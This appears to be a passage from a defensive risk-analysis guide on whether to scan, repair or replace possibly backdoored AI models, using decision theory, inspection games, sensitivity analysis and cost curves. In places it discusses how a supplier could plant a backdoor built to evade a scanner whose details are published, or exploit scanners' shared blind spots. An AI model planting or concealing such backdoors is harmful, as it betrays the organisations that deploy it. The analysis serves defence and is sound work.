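The best scanning rate is 75%, because scanning more than that deters no additional suppliers. A company that assumed p would stay at 1% would scan every model and expect to lose $4,130, more than twice the $1,763 in the table. If half of the malicious suppliers could attack for $100, p would stay at 0.5% or more, and the company should scan every model.

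This kind of analysis doesn't have to assume that the supplier is rational. The company could include a 5% chance that a malicious supplier attacks regardless of the scanning rate. It could also allow for a supplier who misjudges the rate. But a supplier's beliefs may include beliefs about the company's beliefs, and Rios Insua and colleagues note that modelling these explicitly can lead to an endless series of decision problems. In practice, the analyst has to limit how many levels of belief to model.

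Each method replaces one kind of guess with another:

| Method | What the company must estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior probability | p | The attacker doesn't react |
| Zero-sum game | How well each attack works against each defence | The attacker gains exactly what the company loses |
| Inspection game | c and G | Both sides know the payoffs and choose their best response |
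| Adversarial risk analysis | Probabilities for c, G and the way the attacker decides | The possibilities include the real attacker |

Adversarial risk analysis best represents what the company doesn't know, but it needs the most inputs, and Brown and Cox's objection still applies. A company that has never thought of a kind of attacker will give that attacker a probability of zero. For a popular public model, where one company's policy hardly affects the attacker, a fixed p is simpler and probably good enough. The extra work makes more sense for a large customer with its own suppliers, or for a site that checks every model it hosts.

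### Whether to publish the scanning policy

A company that can deter its suppliers has good reason to publish its scanning rate. In the inspection game, where the supplier has to guess the rate, the company's expected loss is about $2,040 per model. If it commits publicly to scanning slightly more than 75% of models, a supplier with costs of $40,000 should never attack. The company then pays only for scans and false alarms, about $1,125 per model. This policy is better than never scanning when m is above about 0.11%, so deterrence can justify scanning at a slightly lower risk than the usual break-even probability.

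The suppliers have to believe the announcement. Once the attacks stop, each $1,500 scan will seem wasteful, and the company will be tempted to skip it. Writing the scanning rate into supply contracts, or having an outside auditor check it, would make the announcement more credible.

The company has to choose which models to scan unpredictably, even if the scanning rate is public. If it always skips every fourth model, a supplier can wait and send a backdoored model fourth. Randomising saves $375 per clean model compared with scanning everything, which is worthwhile for a site that receives 1,000 models a month but not for a company that downloads two a year.

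Publishing the details of the scanner is riskier. It would let outside researchers find weaknesses and measure the hit rate independently, but it could also help an attacker design a backdoor that the scanner misses. With qG at $100,000 and c at $40,000, deterrence requires a hit rate of at least 60%. If publication reduced the hit rate from 80% to 50%, no scanning rate would deter the supplier. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scanning rate and the general method but keep the threshold and the exact test inputs secret.

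Keeping a second scanner in reserve helps only if the company uses it often enough. Suppose a supplier can design a backdoor to evade either of two scanners completely, but the other scanner still catches it 80% of the time. If the company picks one scanner at random for each model, it catches only 40% of these backdoors, too few to deter the supplier. Running both scanners on 75% of models restores the deterrent. If the scanners' false alarms are independent, this costs about $2,210 per model, nearly twice as much as using one scanner that the supplier can't evade.

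## Which decisions hold up when the inputs are uncertain?

In the worked case, scanning is the cheapest option at a prior probability of 1%, with an expected loss of $4,130. The sensitivity analysis in this table changes one input at a time, holding the others at their original values, to show how far each can move before another option becomes cheaper. The ranges are invented and deliberately wide.

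| Input | Range | Cheapest at the low end | Cheapest at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability, p | 0.1% to 10% | Deploy, $1,000 | Repair, $18,000 |
| Expected loss if a backdoor exists, qL | $100,000 to $10 million | Deploy, $1,000 | Repair, $18,000 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 1% to 20% | Scan, $3,338 | Scan, $7,100 |
| Accuracy loss, A | $2,000 to $32,000 | Repair, $3,000 | Scan, $4,130 |

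Errors in p or qL can change the decision. Scanning is cheapest while qL is between about $266,000 and $5.9 million, if the company still replaces any model with a confirmed backdoor. The false-alarm rate f changes the total cost, but scanning stays cheapest until f reaches about 30%. The accuracy loss doesn't affect the cost of scanning, and it changes the decision only if it falls below $3,130, when repairing becomes cheaper.

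These results hold for a prior of 1%. At 0.3%, which is closer to the point where scanning and deploying cost the same, deploying becomes cheapest once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 8.6%. Raising that rate from 1% to 20% shrinks the range of priors where scanning is cheapest from 0.10%–4.5% to 0.61%–2.2%. An input that doesn't change the decision when varied alone can therefore change it for a company whose prior is near a boundary.

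*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) recommends using sensitivity analysis to decide which inputs to research further. In the worked case, those inputs are p and qL. The company will probably make faster progress on qL, because it can list the coding agent's permissions but may never learn much about the model's training data.

### Errors that multiply

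The expected loss of deploying the model is p × q × L. Suppose the company's best guesses for p, q and L are the original 1%, 0.2 and $5 million, but each could be three times too high or too low. If all three are too high, the true expected loss is about $370. If all three are too low, it is $270,000, which is 729 times as much.

Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each threefold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. The error factor for the product is then 3^√3, or about 6.7, instead of 27. The 90% range for the expected loss runs from about $1,500 to $67,000.

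The mean of that distribution is about $19,500, because the true value can be much further above $10,000 than below it. A company that multiplies three middling guesses would therefore underestimate the expected loss by about half. It would still make the right choice in this example, because on the same assumptions scanning has an expected loss of about $6,200 and repairing about $10,000.

Disagreements about inputs can grow when the inputs are multiplied together. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts, and language models playing the part of experts, how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small company. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack,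 were up to 70% lower. The method multiplies three such quantities by a probability of success, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

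### Errors that go together

Inputs can also depend on each other. An attacker who is good enough to evade a scan may be good enough to do more damage afterwards. The averages in this invented example match the worked case:

| Attacker | Share of backdoors | Hit rate | qL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 90% | $500,000 |
| Skilled | 20% | 40% | $3,000,000 |
| Average | | 80% | $1,000,000 |

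Using the averages, a backdoored model that goes through the scan leaves an expected loss of 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000 from missed backdoors. The true figure is

0.8 × 0.1 × $500,000 + 0.2 × 0.6 × $3,000,000 = $400,000.

The backdoors that the scanner misses are mostly the expensive ones, which raises the expected loss of scanning from $4,130 to $6,130 at a prior probability (p) of 1%. Scanning is still the cheapest option at that prior, but repairing becomes cheaper than scanning when p is above about 1.8%, instead of 4.0%.

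A company can allow for this by estimating each type of attacker separately, as the table does. Murray and colleagues use a more general version of this approach. They represent an attack as a network of events, in which a shared cause such as the attacker's skill can affect several steps. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every input from its range and calculates the result. Each draw uses one expert's answers throughout, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently pessimistic totals.

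They acknowledge that the method leaves out some links, such as that more attackers might try an attack that is more likely to succeed. It also probably underestimates the total when losses are heavy-tailed. According to *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), finance and insurance have well-developed tools for both problems, but researchers have only recently started using them for AI.

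### When the estimate is smaller than the chance of a mistake

A wide range for each input doesn't cover the possibility that the whole calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when the calculated probability is very small. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, the full probability is

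P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A company will probably calculate its expected loss in a spreadsheet, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%, though many of those errors probably had little effect.

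The main example comes from particle physics. An influential analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed that the safety argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but the experts had still missed a real flaw in the original argument.

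Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The second is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of evidence would be enough. They reply that independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail together. They also apply the method to their own paper and find that even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

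(The argument has reached legal scholarship too. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses it to question a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.)

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation, and all three can affect a backdoor scan:

- The theory may be wrong. For instance, this backdoored model may not have memorised its poisoned examples, although the scanner relies on that.
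- The model of the situation may be wrong, because the attacker used a kind of backdoor that was absent from the scanner's tests.
- Someone may have made a plain mistake, such as scanning a different version of the file from the one the company deployed.

In the worked case, a model that passes the scan has a 0.21% chance of containing a backdoor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scan was worthless for one of these reasons, in which case the probability stays at 1%. The overall probability is then about 0.29%. This is a modest increase, but it strengthens the case for a second scanner that works on a different principle and performs equally well. At 0.21%, using one would save the company only about $60 on average. At 0.29%, it would save about $650. (If the company has already lowered the hit rate to allow for unfamiliar backdoors, it shouldn't count them again here.)

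The effect is much larger when the calculated probability is tiny. Suppose the model passes five scanners whose errors are supposedly independent. Starting from a 1% probability of a backdoor, Bayes' rule gives about 1 in 240,000. But if there is a 1% chance that all five share a blind spot that makes them useless, the probability is about 1 in 9,600, or 25 times higher. Adding a sixth scanner of the same kind would hardly lower that probability.

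This matters only when qL is large. If qL is $1 million, the expected loss rises from $4 to $104, which isn't worth acting on. If qL is $1 billion, it rises from about $4,200 to $104,000, so a company should be willing to pay $50,000 to remove the model's most dangerous permissions, even after five clean scans.

### Choosing without a single value for p

Suppose the company can say only that p is between 0.1% and 10%. The break-even probabilities rule out replacement across that range. Deploying is the best option if p is below 0.20%, scanning is best between 0.20% and 4.0%, and repairing is best above 4.0%. The company doesn't need an exact value for p, but it still has to judge which of these three ranges contains it.

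Cost curves help with a narrower question, which is whether to use a particular detector. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot a detector's performance for every combination of prior probability and error costs. In the worked case, a missed backdoor costs an extra $920,000 (M) and a false alarm costs $20,000 (I). The horizontal axis combines these costs with the prior:

x = pM / [pM + (1 − p)I].

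At x = 0 only false alarms matter, and at x = 1 only misses do. The vertical axis shows the expected cost of the detector's errors, as a share of what it would cost to get every model wrong:

y = (1 − h)x + f(1 − x).

The detector's line runs straight from f on the left to 1 − h on the right. Treating every model as clean gives the line y = x, and investigating every model gives y = 1 − x. The detector is useful only where its line is below both of the others. Drummond and Holte call this region its operating range. On one dataset from a published comparison of training methods, they found that giving every case the same answer would have worked better than any of the classifiers at two of the comparison's four cost ratios.

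In the worked case, the scanner's operating range is 0.059 to 0.826 on the horizontal axis. This corresponds to priors between 0.14% and 9.4%, which covers nearly all of the company's range. But the curve leaves out the price of the scan and the option of repairing the model without scanning. It therefore shows the scanner as the better choice at a prior of 8%, although repairing without scanning is about $6,500 cheaper.

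Cost curves are more useful for comparing detectors. Of the three scanner settings described earlier, the strict one has the lowest line when p is below about 0.43%, the medium one from about 0.43% to 2.5%, and the loose one from 2.5% to about 15%. If one setting had the lowest line everywhere, the company could choose it without knowing p or the costs. The curves don't show how many dollars any setting would cost, because the vertical axis is relative.

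Drummond and Holte also describe a way to use vague knowledge, which they credit to Adams and Hand. Experts put a rough probability distribution over the possible conditions, and the company then averages the costs. In the worked case, only the average value of p matters, but it depends heavily on how the experts spread probability between 0.1% and 10%. Two ways of spreading it lead to different decisions, and neither is obviously the neutral one. If every value is equally likely, the average is 5.05%, and repairing is cheapest. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that p is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is about 2.15%, and scanning is cheapest.

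A worst-case rule doesn't require the company to choose a distribution for p. The company finds each option's highest expected loss over the range and picks the option where this is lowest. None of the expected losses falls as p rises, so only the top of the range, 10%, matters. There, repairing has the lowest expected loss, $18,000. If p is really 1%, though, repairing costs $4,870 more than scanning. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves more generally that planning for the worst case can't give a better result than the best decision for the conditions you expect.

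The worst-case rule makes most sense against an attacker who can choose p. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the defender's worst case as the attacker's best option within its budget. But many suppliers have no wish to attack, and assuming the worst case about them is far too pessimistic.

Minimax regret also accounts for the loss from being too cautious. The regret of an option is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best option for the same value of p. The company chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

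| Option | Regret if p is 0.1% | Regret if p is 10% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | $0 | $82,000 | $82,000 |
| Scan | $763 | $9,800 | $9,800 |
| Repair | $7,100 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Replace | $59,000 | $42,000 | $59,000 |

Minimax regret also favours repairing, but by less than $3,000. If the top of the range were between 4.0% and about 8.3% instead of 10%, minimax regret would favour scanning, while the worst-case rule would still favour repairing. Below 4.0%, both rules would favour scanning.

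The top of the range therefore strongly affects both rules, and it often has the least evidence behind it. A company should put more effort into finding out whether 10% is plausible than into choosing between the rules. For example, the two rules agree once the range is based on each model's history, as it was earlier. Both favour scanning the well-known developer's release, where p is between 0.02% and 0.6%, and repairing the anonymous fine-tune, where p is between 0.5% and 9.4%.

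No rule gives one answer for every company. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) proves this for a related choice, whether to filter an ambiguous input that may contain an attack or let the model process it. Any fixed policy gives the wrong answer for some combination of losses. Real systems have more options, such as running an action in a sandbox or asking a person, but the best one still depends on the deployment.

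### Pricing the replacement instead

In August 2026, Kovrr, which sells risk-quantification software, proposed leaving p out. Its *You Cannot Price Model Poisoning, So Price the Switch* (2026) argues that nobody can observe how common backdoors are, because ordinary tests miss them and published attacks are only demonstrations. A company can, however, work out what it would cost to stop using a model tomorrow, including testing the replacement, repeating any fine-tuning, rewriting prompts, checking every workflow that depends on the model, and paying for downtime and unfinished contracts.

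Kovrr suggests three uses for this figure. A company should depend less on a model that it can't verify and that would be expensive to replace. It should rarely spend more on verifying a model than replacing it would cost. It can also add up the replacement costs of everything that relies on one model to see how exposed it is.

The limit on verification spending is sound if the replacement is sure to be clean, but it is very loose. In the worked case, it would let the company spend up to $60,000, although a scan is worth at most $5,370 at a prior probability of 1%. Kovrr's advice on making replacement cheaper is more useful. A company can route all its calls through one internal interface, keep its prompts portable, and test a second model in advance. If these steps cut S from $60,000 to $15,000, the company could limit its expected loss to $15,000 for any p, again assuming the new model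 is clean.

Kovrr acknowledges that replacement cost doesn't include the damage a backdoor does before anyone finds it, and that its method doesn't work if no other model can do the job. The first limit is serious because an email classifier and a coding agent might both cost $60,000 to replace, but a successful attack could cause losses of $20,000 with the classifier and $5 million with the agent.

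A company that refuses to estimate p still acts as if p were in a particular range. If its only options were to keep the model or replace it, keeping it would make sense only if p were below $60,000 / $1,000,000, or 6%. Once scanning and repairing are available, deploying the model as it is makes sense only if p is below 0.20%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument about disasters from advanced AI: when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

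Kovrr also goes too far in claiming that there can never be a base rate. A large survey with a backdoor scanner, like the one costed earlier, could give an upper bound on the base rate of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. Kovrr's claim is right about ordinary testing. A result in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) implies that if a safe model and an unsafe one produce the same pattern of test results, an evaluator starting from even odds can do no better than guess.

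Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), has reached much the same view of the probability, apparently independently. Its *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* describes a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each covering losses up to $2 million. Of the insurer's customers, 4,000 use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned its underlying model. No insurer has a record of such an event, and Gen Re considers its probability "not estimable", but the insurer can calculate that it would pay at most $8 billion.

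Gen Re proposes limiting the loss in the contract. Capping each customer's claim for this kind of event at $100,000 reduces the maximum loss to $400 million, however likely the event is. The cap protects the insurer, but its customers bear any losses above it. Both companies also have products to sell, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* supports part of their case, though it doesn't discuss backdoors. It points out that counts of AI incidents mean little when nobody knows how many times people used the systems.

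In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters that have never happened, and that underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. A US government programme already does part of this for terrorism. It asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specific imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to stay independent, and they accept that the process can't remove all the uncertainty. A company with one model could do a small version of this by describing a few specific attacks and having someone else estimate p, q and L for each.

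### What to write down

Whatever rule the company uses, somebody will eventually need to know where the numbers came from. Kovrr recommends recording what the company checked and what it took on trust, and gives the example "Publisher verified, hash pinned, training data unverified". (Pinning a hash means storing a file's digital fingerprint so that later changes can be detected.) This is more useful than recording only that the company checked the model's provenance.

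The record should also give a range and a source for each input, and say what would make the company estimate it again. The sensitivity analysis can supply many of these triggers, because it shows where the decision would change. For the worked case at a prior probability of 1%, the main entries might be:

| Input | Range | Source | Not verified | Estimate again if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1% to 10% | Judgements about everyone who handled the model | Training data, identity of the fine-tuner | The model or a related one changes, or someone confirms a backdoor in either |
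| qL | $100,000 to $10 million | The agent's permissions, published breach costs | How quickly staff would stop an attack | New permissions could raise L above $29 million |
| h | 40% to 80% | The scanner developer's tests | Kinds of backdoor outside those tests | New evidence suggests h is below 27% |
| f | 1% to 20% | Tests on a few clean models | Whether those models resemble this one | False alarms approach 30% of clean models |
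| A | $2,000 to $32,000 | Accuracy before and after a trial repair | Rare tasks missing from the accuracy test | A gentler repair costs less than $3,130 |

The record should include the decision, the date, the options the company rejected and any inputs it treated as independent. If the company considered only scanning the model and replacing it, for example, a later reader needs to know that nobody had estimated the cost of repairing it.

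*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends updating estimates as people evaluate models and observe new behaviour, but warns that experts can give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Writing down the triggers for an update in advance helps, because the company can then check whether the latest news concerns an input to its estimate.

Some inputs will become easier to estimate as the company scans more models. Suppose it scans 40 more, the scanner flags 12, and investigators find that all 40 are clean. If the false-alarm rate f were 5%, the company would have expected about two alarms, so it should raise its estimate of f before it pays for another scan.
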